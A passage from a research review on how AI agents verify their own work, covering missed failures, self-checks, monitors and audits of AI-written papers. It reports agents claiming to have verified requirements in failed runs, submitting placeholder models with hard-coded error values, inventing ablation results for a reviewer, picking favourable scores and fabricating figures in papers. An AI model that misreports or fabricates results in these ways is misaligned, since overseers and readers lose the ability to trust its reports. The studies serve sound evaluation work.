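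GPT-5.2 still solved 71.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.0 percent for MiniMax M2. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways that this count leaves out, such as running the project's existing tests or a short command. The study by Luo and colleagues counted any inspection of the solution as a check, and found that GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, started one after every complete solution.

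A test file doesn't necessarily contain strict tests. In files from the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, Chen and colleagues found more print statements than assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. For example, an assertion could stop the program if a return rate didn't match its counts. If the program only prints the rate, the model has to detect the error itself.

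Newer models still approve wrong solutions of their own. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the benchmark. They found that final checks against criteria the agents had set themselves often missed real errors, but they did not measure a detection rate. Of 45 failed runs by Kimi K3, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. Because these were all failed runs, they don't show how often such a claim is true.

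### Checks on intermediate figures

Luo and colleagues excluded everything before the first complete solution, so an agent got no credit for testing its calculations as it went along. They suggest studying checks on intermediate outputs in future work. No study published in 2026 appears to have measured how often agents check intermediate values or how many errors those checks catch.

The closest evidence comes from the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined. The most common decisive error, found in 30.7 percent of these runs, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an assumption about the task or its environment that it had not verified.

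In one such run, an agent had to create a shared folder at a given location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder there. It created the folder elsewhere, then checked the access rights and found them as expected. The folder was still in the wrong place because the agent never tested its initial assumption that it lacked permission.

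Many agents also checked their work too late. In 28 percent of the failed runs, the agent passed a point from which it never recovered, then spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. These runs continued for a median of nine steps after that point.

These figures don't show what share of their intermediate results agents check. Zhao and colleagues looked for the decisive error in each failed run, so they did not count untested assumptions that happened to be true.

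## Can agents find and fix the errors that their own checks miss?

Luo and colleagues measured how often agents repaired errors that a check had exposed. An agent might be able to repair the errors its checks miss too, if it were alerted to them some other way. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested this with programs that agents had written. They made the programs fail, recorded whether the programs' own checks raised an alarm, and then called the agent back after every failure, with or without an alarm.

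### Programs that run without the agent

In this study, an agent writes a program for a task, improves it through trial runs and then leaves it to run on its own. In the arcade game Seaquest, the program steers a submarine that picks up divers and brings them to the surface. Other programs play Kangaroo, also an arcade game, and Craftax, a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated apps for payments, music and mail.

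Some of the program formats also require the agent to write checks. The agent lists the assumptions its rules rely on, such as what an action uses up or achieves, and writes a check for each one that runs at every step. Each result confirms the assumption, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The check raises an alarm once there are at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations. In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough. Only the task score determines which version of a program is kept, so the agent isn't rewarded for writing good checks.

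Cao and colleagues then changed the environment but not the program. One change to Seaquest makes divers swim away from the submarine. One change to AppWorld makes the payment app swap the sender and receiver in its lists of transactions, so the program gets the wrong names, which is a silent error. The researchers kept a change only if the task was still possible.

They use these definitions:

- task failure: over ten episodes (games or days), the program's mean score is less than half of its score in the original environment
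- missed failure: the checks raise an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes
- repaired failure: after the agent has revised the program, it again reaches at least half of its original score
- detection gap: the share of all failures that the checks missed and the agent then repaired

Suppose a Seaquest program averages 2.0 rescues per game, but only 0.6 after a change. The program has failed because its average fell by more than half. If its checks raise an alarm in only three of the ten games, they have missed the failure. If the agent then revises the program and its average rises to 1.4, the agent has repaired a failure that the checks missed.

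The agent gets one repair session per failure. Nobody tells it what has changed, but it can run the program in the changed environment.

### Half or more of the failures raised no alarm

The main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol. Its programs did well before the changes. In service autoscaling, for example, they met the target in about 15 of 16 hours, up from 0.7 of 16 before the agent improved them.

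| Domain | Programs with checks | Failures | Missed by the program's checks | Missed by a simple rule on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 20 | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo | 6 | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Service autoscaling | 4 | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld | 4 | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax | 3 | 8 | 0% | 25% |

Checking programs written by other models did no better. In service autoscaling, checks from six other models missed 65 percent of failures, and in AppWorld, checks from three open models missed 82 percent.

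The simple rule counts successes, such as rescues or hours on target. It raises an alarm when an episode's count falls below half of the program's average in 20 normal episodes. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and autoscaling, it gave a false alarm in at most 5 percent of unchanged episodes. The comparison favours the rule, because the rule applies nearly the same criterion that defines a failure, and the programs' own checks had no normal episodes to compare with. Still, the agent could have written a similar check for Seaquest, where a program can count its rescues, but an AppWorld program has no such count because it can't observe whether its report is correct.

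The Seaquest checks also raised false alarms in 21 percent of unchanged episodes. They raised an alarm in 159 combinations of a program and a change, but only 81 of these were failures. A more sensitive rule that raised an alarm after a single contradiction would have missed only 11 percent of failures, but it would have raised false alarms in 79 percent of unchanged episodes.

### The agent repaired most of the missed failures

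When Cao and colleagues called Codex back, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs in formats without checks, which could not raise an alarm. Among programs with checks, the detection gap was 48 percent of failures in Seaquest, 64 percent in autoscaling and 89 percent in AppWorld. The repairs restored well over the required half of original performance. Repaired Seaquest programs, for example, kept an average of 81 percent under the change, up from 5 percent before repair.

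These repair rates are far higher than the 49 percent that Luo and colleagues found for terminal agents. But the tasks differ, and the agent here already had working programs before the change, so it only had to get them working again.

It made no difference whether the call came with a report, a bare alert or no information. The call itself may have been enough of a hint, since the agent could then run its program and watch it fail. Codex could also recognize failures from recordings alone. Given unlabelled recordings of Seaquest, it judged the program to be failing in 94 percent of the failed episodes and in 9 percent of the episodes in which a change had done no harm.

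Weaker models were less able to fix an error after being alerted to it. In service autoscaling, the detection gap was only about 10 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B because most of their repairs failed, so better error detection would have helped them little.

To estimate how much the missed alarms reduced performance, Cao and colleagues combined the recorded episodes into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. They measured total task success as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change. In Seaquest, this share was 0.35 if the agent was never called, 0.46 if the program's own checks triggered the call, and 0.86 if the agent was called on the day of the change. Perfect repairs would have raised the 0.46 by only 0.01 if the calls still depended on the program's own checks.

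False alarms caused part of this loss. Each deployment allowed only one repair session, and in 24 of 61 Seaquest deployments the checks used it up before anything had changed. If false alarms had not used up repair sessions, the program's own checks would have reached 0.60.

### What the checks didn't cover

One Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a total failure. The program checked that touching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board. When divers began to swim away, the submarine never touched one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, with no alarm in any of the ten games. The program's records contained evidence of the failure, because the number of divers on board no longer changed as it normally does.

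Cao and colleagues attribute most misses to such gaps in coverage. To test this, they left each program unchanged and added checks on more statistics from its records, such as how often a given number changes. Some of the added statistics were informative, meaning they had revealed the same change in other programs. Others were unrelated to the change, and a third set was random.

| Checks | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | Kangaroo |
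|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own | 52% missed | 65% missed | 48% missed |
| With unrelated statistics added | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| With informative statistics added | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| With 32 random statistics added | 4% | 4% | 15% |

There were as many unrelated statistics as informative ones, so the improvement didn't come from having more checks. Random statistics worked only in large numbers. In Seaquest, one random statistic missed 51 percent of failures, eight missed 25 percent and 32 missed 4 percent. A change probably disturbs many statistics at once, so a large random set is likely to include at least one of them.

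This experiment shows that the records contained the evidence, but not that an agent would have found it. The researchers had to know what had changed to choose the informative statistics, and all the statistics came from a monitor they had built. The monitor learned each statistic's normal range from 20 normal episodes. It missed few failures in the arcade games and autoscaling, but it also raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where a change did no harm. In AppWorld, it missed 61 percent of failures.

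The agent's existing checks caught more failures when the researchers counted how often each one applied and compared the counts with those from normal episodes. A check that suddenly stopped giving verdicts could then raise an alarm too. This reduced the share of missed Seaquest failures to 15 percent, with false alarms in 4 percent of unchanged episodes. The researchers chose the settings on the same data, which favours the method. With the same settings, the method missed 11 to 20 percent of the failures of other Codex programs, but 48 percent of those of the six other models.

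Agents also write tests with poor coverage for ordinary engineering calculations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts into categories 249 failed submissions from agents that wrote finite element programs, which calculate how structures deform under load. In one category, the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. In another, the agent took a general property of the results as proof that the numbers were right. Such properties can hold even when the answer is wrong. For instance, the forces at a beam's supports add up to the load on the beam even if the program uses the wrong stiffness for the material.

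### Telling the agent what its checks are for

Outside AppWorld, the instructions in the main experiment did not mention that the program would run alone or that an alarm would call the agent back. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions for 16 new Codex sessions and compared them with 16 sessions without it. They explained in the paragraph that the game might change without notice and that only a broken assumption could call the agent back. They also told the agent to write assumptions that would break whenever the program could no longer achieve its mission.

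In Seaquest, the checks then missed 6 percent of failures instead of 69 percent. In AppWorld, the same experiment reduced the share of missed failures from 95 percent to zero. The researchers had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld.

All 16 Seaquest programs written with the paragraph checked whether rescues continued within a time limit, and none of the 16 written without it did. The agents' checks on how the game works did not improve. Without the new progress checks, the programs would have missed 70 percent of their failures, while the progress checks alone would have missed 11 percent. Cao and colleagues did this breakdown after seeing the results.

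Checking that a touched diver comes on board resembles an instrument audit, because it tests a mechanism the program uses to get its result. Checking that rescues continue is closer to a result audit. So on the same 84 failures, checks on results caught far more than checks on the mechanisms that produce them.

In AppWorld, the new checks compared figures that should agree. For example, they tested whether an app's filtered list matched the one the program got by filtering the full list itself, and whether the entries in a list matched the detailed records. This is close to self-reconciliation, although the program compared the apps' answers, not the figures in its own report. The programs with these checks were about three times as long as the standard ones. On days without a change, 96 percent of their reports were correct, compared with 100 percent for the standard programs.

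It isn't clear which part of the paragraph made the difference, because it described both the purpose of the checks and what they should detect. In AppWorld, the standard instructions already said that the program would run every day with nobody checking its report, and the checks still missed 95 percent of failures. The explicit instruction to detect any loss of a correct report may therefore have mattered more than the description of the deployment.

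The paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld:

| Model | Missed without the paragraph | Missed with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Mistral-Medium-3.5 only appeared to get worse at detection. Without the paragraph, half of its programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed, so they caught every failure by accident.

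Asking for as much coverage as possible didn't work either. When the researchers told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of unchanged episodes. Requiring Codex to test its monitor on normal games first only lowered that rate to 99.6 percent. Each monitor had passed its own final test, but that test typically used six recorded games, too few to show how much normal games vary.

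### How far these results apply

To avoid favouring their own expectations, Cao and colleagues had separate Codex sessions, which had not seen the programs, write all but nine of the changes. In Seaquest, the checks missed 59 percent of failures under the Codex-written changes and 39 percent under the nine that the researchers wrote. How often such changes happen in real use is unknown, and a few of them caused most of the failures. Five of the 25 Seaquest changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the main experiment, counting programs with and without checks. In the repair experiment, three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures.

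The samples outside Seaquest are also small. When the researchers pooled all standard programs with checks and allowed for the small number of changes, the 95 percent interval for missed failures was 40 to 83 percent in Seaquest, 8 to 100 percent in Kangaroo, and 73 to 93 percent in AppWorld. Only the AppWorld interval was entirely above 50 percent.

Another weakness of the AppWorld result is that Cao and colleagues chose its definition of failure after the two they had fixed in advance produced too few failures to analyse. Under the third definition, a day fails unless the whole report is correct. They then registered that definition, wrote 16 new programs and found the 95 percent miss rate, so the result doesn't rest only on a definition chosen afterwards.

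Of the study's 120 registered predictions, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 could not be decided, and one held for four of five models. Some of the failures don't count against the main finding, because they concerned the researchers' own monitor or how much the extra paragraph would help. But the failures show how hard it was to predict results from one domain or model to the next.

Silent failures also occur when nobody changes the environment. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on standard benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8 percent), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal and did not report a failure. This percentage doesn't measure how often checks miss errors, because the other runs may have ended without an answer for reasons unrelated to checking.

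Codex was absent when its programs failed, but agents that are still at work also rarely notice their earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents that add features to a program in stages. After a stage had failed hidden tests, the agents left the earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed, and they hardly changed how they worked. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15 percent of its tool calls on testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had passed or failed. Broader tests gave only modest assurance. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9 percent of the time when the agent's tests covered every stated requirement, compared with 42.1 percent when they covered only some.

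### Agents that correct their own instruments

Agents can find faults in their own tools. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs on 21 tasks, including programming contests and geometry problems. It has up to 100 attempts per task and delegates each one to a helper agent, choosing which earlier program the helper starts from. During the run, it can also write and replace the tools it uses to measure and select programs. Ahmed and colleagues checked the records of one run per task and found that the agent corrected at least one of its own tools or earlier revisions in every run.

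In one contest task, the agent wrote a rule to keep the five best programs and discard the rest. It noticed that strong programs had disappeared while a weak one survived, and found that the rule kept the five weakest. After fixing the rule, the agent restored a discarded program from which the final winner descended. In another task, it wrote a check for programs that had become worse at completing a puzzle. The check never flagged any because it counted every legal output as a completed puzzle. After the agent fixed it, the check flagged a program that completed twelve fewer puzzles than its predecessor.

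The agent sometimes also tested its results. After recording a speedup of 3.29 for one program, it measured the unchanged program four more times and got 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. It concluded that a single measurement was too noisy and began to rank programs by their averages. The agent used repeated measurements to rank programs in five of the 21 runs. In other runs, it repeated a measurement to check a result but didn't use it for ranking.

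Some of these instrument audits began with a suspicious figure. In one run, the agent meant to give its helpers a mixture of instructions. When it counted what they had received, it found that 28 of 32 attempts had started with the instruction to repair a program, and it traced this to a faulty rule of its own.

The scaffold partly prompted these corrections. It is designed to let the agent revise its own methods, and it returns control between rounds of attempts so that the agent can examine the outcome. But the agent decided what to examine and which tool to change.

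The record also can't show how many faults the agent missed. Ahmed and colleagues mention some, including a sign error in a rule for choosing what to improve next and arithmetic inconsistencies in some of the instructions the agent gave its helpers. They don't give a total, so there is no detection rate to compare with the miss rates in Seaquest or AppWorld.

### Instrument and result audits on the same runs

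Agents may audit their instruments more readily than their results, but no published study appears to compare how often they do each on the same runs. The idea is an inference from separate studies that used different agents, tasks and definitions. *Organon* shows that an agent can repeatedly correct its tools, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* shows that an agent's standard checks can leave out the result.

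The breakdown of the Seaquest checks comes closest to a direct comparison, because it applies both kinds of check to the same failures. But it measures what the checks caught in a game after the agent had received special instructions. It doesn't show how often an agent analysing data would test its script or figures.

Other studies record agents' checks but don't separate them in this way. Luo and colleagues count all checks together. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) sorts the actions of agents that reanalysed data from a well-known study of minimum wages. Its eight categories include one for inspecting the data and another that combines verifying scripts with verifying estimates. Nearly all the agents began by inspecting the data, partly because their instructions encouraged it.

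*Agent-R²* (2026) defines separate measures for fixing numerical errors and for re-checking the finished document, and applies both to the same trajectories. It counts an error only if a tool's output shows a sign of one, such as an error message, so it misses silent errors. It also counts merely opening the file again after writing it as a re-check.

In one *ClawLoop* run, the agent recomputed its total revenue and found a fault in its checking script. It also confirmed that the category revenues added up to the totals in another part of its report. One run can't show how often agents do this.

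Counting such audits is difficult because an agent may correct a value without mentioning it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returns a plausible but wrong value. Some agents received a wrong value and later used a different one, often the correct one, without calling the calculator again or saying it was wrong. Counting complaints about the calculator would miss these corrections. Checking which values the agents used would catch them, but couldn't show whether an agent had tested the calculator, tested the result or worked out the answer itself.

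## Do agents' conclusions agree with their own numbers?

An agent can calculate a figure correctly and then draw a conclusion that the figure contradicts. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had AI systems run experiments and write papers about them. One of these papers claimed "sub-millisecond latency", although its results table gave 7.9 milliseconds. The researchers call such contradictions the most damaging failure in the papers that an automated reviewer rejected.

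Anyone who compares the sentence with the table can find that error. An error is harder to find when the conclusion is an explanation. The agent may report a real difference but give a reason for it that its own data rule out.

### Right results with wrong explanations

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested agents on a particle physics problem. The agent gets a program that simulates muons and electrons flying past a light detector in ice. Both particles produce flashes of light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agent has to find out whether the arrival times alone can distinguish the two particles.

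A muon travels in a straight line, and one short stretch of its path sends light directly at the detector, so many photons arrive almost together and a few arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (ns). The share of photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first one, called the early share below, is therefore a good measure to tell the two apart. It is higher for muons when the particle passes 10 or 20 metres from the detector. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per event, which is too few for a reliable result from one run.

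The standard deviation of the arrival times, an alternative measure, is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but about the same for both particles at 10 metres.

Eulig gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, using four prompts:

| Prompt | What the agent received | Right result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 |
| Five steps | Fixed distances and required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 |
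| Formula supplied | The early share and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 |
| Misleading background | Two statements about the expected result, one false and one only partly true | 1 of 5 |

Eulig calls an episode "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" if the agent's method reproduced its claimed result on its own data, but its explanation contradicted the data or was broader than the data supported. This happened in 4 of the 20 episodes, and in 3 of 8 further episodes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

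These totals include episodes in which the error was impossible or unlikely. In 7 of the 28, the agent gave no explanation for its final measure, often because the measure was just a photon count. In another 7, the prompt supplied the formula and the physics. In 7 of the remaining 14, the agent got the right result but explained it incorrectly.

The zero for the five-step prompt is also less reassuring than it looks. Four of the five agents abandoned arrival times and used photon counts or a combination of measures, so they offered no timing explanation that could be wrong. With the same prompt, both Gemini models gave explanations that their data contradicted.

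### Episode 19

In episode 19, the agent received the misleading background, which included the statement that electrons should have the higher early share. The agent calculated the early shares, found that muons had the higher one, and rejected the statement. All five agents with this prompt did the same.

The agent then chose the standard deviation as its main measure. It argued that muons emit light from a range of positions, which produces "a 10–15 ns intrinsic arrival-time spread". But in its own table, the standard deviation at 10 metres was 6.73 ns for muons and 6.52 ns for electrons.

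The agent may have meant the full range of arrival times, which is always larger than the standard deviation. That would remove the conflict between 10–15 ns and 6.73 ns, but the explanation still wouldn't fit the table. According to Eulig, the effect the agent described should separate the particles most clearly at 10 metres, where the table shows almost no difference. Eulig also removed the latest 5 percent of photons from each muon event, using data from all the episodes that had calculated this measure. The average standard deviation at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, so most of it came from a few late photons.

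The agent had rejected the early share, saying that the difference did not keep the same direction. But its own table showed a higher value for muons at every distance: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 metres.

The agent had some reason to be cautious about 25 metres. Across all episodes, the early share pointed the wrong way in 11 of 26 runs there, compared with 5 of 26 for the standard deviation. But at 10 metres the early share was right in every run, while the standard deviation pointed the wrong way in 10 of 25. The agent had therefore recommended the standard deviation for all distances, even though it could not reliably distinguish the particles at the shortest distance.

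### Two checks on an explanation

Eulig proposes two checks. The first, a regime-shift check, tests the explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it:

- write down the agent's explanation
- derive from it which group should have the larger value under other conditions
- find the data for those conditions or run one more simulation
- if the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before accepting the claim

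This check flagged episode 19 and the three Gemini episodes. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons should have a larger standard deviation than muons at every distance. Its table showed this at 10 metres (5.68 ns for electrons, 4.73 ns for muons) but the reverse at 20 metres (9.10 ns for electrons, 10.25 ns for muons). In all four episodes, the agent's own table already contradicted its conclusion.

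The other check recalculates a measure known to work, using the same data. It flagged the three open-ended episodes, in which the agents had also calculated an early share but defined "early" as the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's time range. This definition inflates the early share of events with a long range. Suppose the last photon arrives after 200 ns in an electron event and after 40 ns in a muon event. The first quarter then lasts 50 ns for the electron but 10 ns for the muon, so more of the electron's light counts as early even if it arrives more slowly.

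At 10 metres, the early share on this definition was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons in the agents' data. All three agents concluded that electron light was more concentrated at the start. With a fixed window of 1 ns, the same data give 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, which contradicts that conclusion. None of the agents made this calculation, so the contradiction did not appear in any table they had produced.

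The recalculation requires someone to know a good measure in advance, so it is unsuitable for new discoveries. The regime-shift check needs only the agent's claim. Neither check can prove an explanation right, because a wrong explanation may still give correct predictions under every condition tested.

Together, the checks flagged all seven wrong explanations, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes and reports no false-alarm rate. Chance can also affect the regime-shift check. In another flagged episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that muons have the larger standard deviation, but its run at 25 metres gave 8.04 ns for muons and 8.89 ns for electrons. When Eulig pooled all runs at that distance, muons did have the larger standard deviation. The prediction that failed the check was correct on average, although Eulig still considers the explanation behind it wrong.

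The study shows that agents can make this kind of error, but not how often they do. It covers one simulated task, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one per prompt for each Gemini model. Eulig alone classified the episodes. The Gemini models ran in different software from Claude, so differences between their results and Claude's may come from the software rather than the models.

A more recent model, Fable 5, also combined correct figures with unsupported statements in a session where it helped prepare *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). The paper reports that the model's tables matched the result files, but that it misdescribed the purpose of one script and based a critique on a part of the design it had not checked. The author noticed because the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent.

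### A law that missed the agent's own observations

DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, also requires an explanation with the final answer. The agent designs experiments, measures how objects move and fits possible laws to its noisy data. It then submits one law as a program. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 31 stored runs from three agents.

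In one run, the submitted law missed the agent's own observations by 3.7 standard deviations of the measurement noise. A correct law would typically miss by about one. The agent had all the data it needed to see that its law didn't fit.

Another agent's force law was wrong even though it fitted all the agent's observations and predicted the benchmark's hidden test cases to within the noise. The agent had experimented only under conditions in which the wrong law gives the same motion as the right one. Comparing the law with the existing data could not have revealed the error, but experiments under other conditions could have.

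He and colleagues then gave an agent two readings after every experiment: how closely its current law fit its data, and what range of settings it had tried. The agent had to acknowledge them in a sentence before continuing. The researchers compared one run with the readings and one without, in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent's error stayed above twenty times the noise level, and its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With them, the agent reasoned that the poor fit suggested missing structure, and it tested whether the kinds of particle differed. Its error fell to about twice the noise level, and its explanation scored 1.0.

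The researchers call this single pair of runs an existence proof. It suggests that this agent could use the evidence once it was required to look at it. In another run, the same readings were at the top of the prompt, but the agent never mentioned them.

### Scores based on the wrong test

A conclusion such as "the model is accurate" also depends on how the agent measured accuracy. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) gave eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy to 15 combinations of AI model and software. The agents had to build models of black-hole mergers, for example, and test them on validation data. A separate program then scored the models on the complete validation set.

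Some agents tested too few cases. For one task with 200 validation simulations, Opus 4.7 used 20 and GPT-5.4 Mini used 64. Their scores may be correct for those samples but don't support a claim about the whole set, which may contain harder cases.

Others calculated the wrong quantity. Three agents used a form of mean absolute error where the task required root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. On the same data, mean absolute error is never larger than root-mean-square error, so this mistake can make a model look better but never worse. Haiku 4.5 went further and submitted empty placeholder models in four tasks, with error values written directly into the code.

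Islam and colleagues also searched the agents' saved code, scores and reports for signs of failure. They used two sets of fixed scripts, one written by Opus 5 and the other by GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets produced 104 and 130 findings. These counts don't give an error rate, because the sets checked for different problems and could record several findings for the same task.

Another script searched the agents' change logs for 21 phrases that might report a negative result. It found none in the logs of nine of the 13 scored agents, although some logs ran to thousands of words. The agents may have described failures in other words, so this is weak evidence that they hid them.

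### Rerunning the code behind a paper

Meng and colleagues reran the code submitted with machine-written papers to check whether the papers reported their scores correctly. This is one part of their Chain-of-Evidence audit, which also checks references, compliance with the task's rules, and whether the described method matches the code. They collected 15 papers from each of five research systems, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The papers covered computing problems such as moving data between cloud providers at the lowest cost.

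A reported score passed if it was within 1 percent of the average of five reruns, or within a wider margin if the reruns varied a lot. The researchers left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the computer's speed, which left 12 papers per system.

| System | Scores confirmed | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | Score from another version of the program (4), different settings on rerun (2), different measure (1) |
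| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | Missing files that made the program crash, a different scoring program, random variation |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | Differences of 1 to 4 percent; one paper gave no score |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | A cost presented as if higher were better |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | None |

Of the 60 papers, 18 failed, but a failed check doesn't necessarily mean that the system invented a number. In one AI Scientist-v2 paper, the submitted program scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. The higher score was real, but it came from a different program, used in an ablation (an experiment that removes or changes part of a method to see what it contributes). Meng and colleagues say that the system picked the most favourable score. However, in one of the four papers with this kind of error, the reported score was 4.7 percent too low, so some of these errors may be mix-ups.

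Several AutoResearchClaw failures are probably weak evidence about honesty. Its programs needed helper files that were missing when the researchers ran them, and scores on one problem varied by 2 to 3 percent from run to run. DeepScientist, by contrast, drew a wrong conclusion from a correct number. Its paper presented a baseline's cost of 1035.1 as the best result when it was the worst.

One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. The rest of the paper was consistent with this error, giving the comparison method a score of 1,537,927.99. Checking either score against the limits of the scale would have exposed the error, but comparing the two scores would not have.

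People confirmed every score failure that the audit flagged, but nobody measured how many wrong claims it missed. Meng and colleagues expect the true failure rate to be higher. ScientistOne's perfect result should also be read with some caution, because the same team built both the system and the audit. The result covers only 12 papers, and a system that reports its score correctly in 80 percent of papers would pass all 12 about 7 percent of the time.

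In one paper, ScientistOne claimed to use a search guided by a language model, but its code contained no calls to one. The paper about ScientistOne lists this as the system's own error, but Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, a post on Google's research site, attribute it to the other systems.

### Invented figures and other mismatches

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues audited a larger sample: 144 papers by AI systems or with an AI as the main author. A coding agent extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numbers in tables and results sections. It compared each one with the paper's code and saved results, and ran the code where necessary. It confirmed 50.0 percent of the claims, classed 21.2 percent as fabricated and could not verify the other 28.8 percent.

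"Fabricated" has a broad meaning here. It covers any conflict between the paper and its data, code or results, including conflicts caused by a programming bug. The reasons that the researchers give make it possible to separate invented figures from other errors. The numbers of claims below are calculated from their percentages:

| Problem | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or simulated values in place of part of an experiment | 524 | 7.5% |
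| Artificial data in place of the real data described | 64 | 0.9% |
| Wrong formula or measure | 282 | 4.0% |
| Steps that differ from the description | 221 | 3.2% |
| Reported value that conflicts with saved results | 177 | 2.5% |
| Programming bug | 41 | 0.6% |
| Reported value that conflicts with a rerun | 21 | 0.3% |
| Mathematically impossible value | 6 | 0.1% |
| Other | 143 | 2.0% |

The claims in the top two rows come closest to invention in the ordinary sense, and they make up 8.4 percent of all claims, or about 40 percent of those classed as fabricated. One paper described its success rate as the share of trials that had reached their goal, but its code had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Wrong formulas and bugs, by contrast, can be honest mistakes. The split is approximate because a language model assigned the reasons.

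The 177 values that conflict with saved results are the clearest cases where agents failed to check a report against its own evidence. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. An agent could have found this error by opening the file. Only six values were impossible in themselves, so checking only for impossible values would have caught very few of the errors.

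A request from a reviewer can also lead an agent to invent results. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. The researchers then told the agent not to invent results and gave it the actual experimental data. They found that giving it the data was particularly important.

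FabScore rarely raises false alarms but appears to miss many errors. Human experts reviewed the claims it flagged as fabricated in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6 percent) when Claude Code was the checking agent, and 270 of 337 (80.1 percent) when Codex was. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the main results because of its higher precision, and did not measure how many fabrications it missed. But the Codex results show that the 30 papers contained at least 270 fabrications. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53 percent of them.

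The overall rate also combines very different sources. Some papers came from a system released in 2024, and others were submitted to a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, with people also contributing to the work. At least one fabrication appeared in 59.3 percent of the accepted conference papers and 81.5 percent of the rejected ones. For FARS, a research system from 2026, 10 percent of papers and 0.4 percent of claims contained fabrications.

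FARS looks less reliable in its developers' own evaluation. *FARS* (2026) reports that an AI integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9 percent). The two audits examined different samples and may have counted different problems, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that the low FabScore rate doesn't measure every kind of integrity problem.

Reviewers find few of these errors when they read a paper without its code. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in the conference's papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them, or 13.8 percent. Among the reviews that identified a fabricated claim, 63.3 percent pointed out a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1 percent mentioned a mismatch between the text and the code.

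## What makes a self-check fire?

An agent can correct a wrong value only if something prompts it to recheck that value. An error message is the most obvious trigger, and agents seldom ignore one. A wrong value that looks normal gives them less reason to recheck.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference by causing faults in the tools that agents used. The tasks came from a public benchmark of simulated services, such as travel booking, stock trading and a file system. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong, and the tools worked normally afterwards. There were four kinds of fault:

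- the tool returned a timeout error
- the tool was no longer available
- the tool rejected the call because of an unknown parameter, as if someone had renamed it
- the tool returned a wrong value in the expected form, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing

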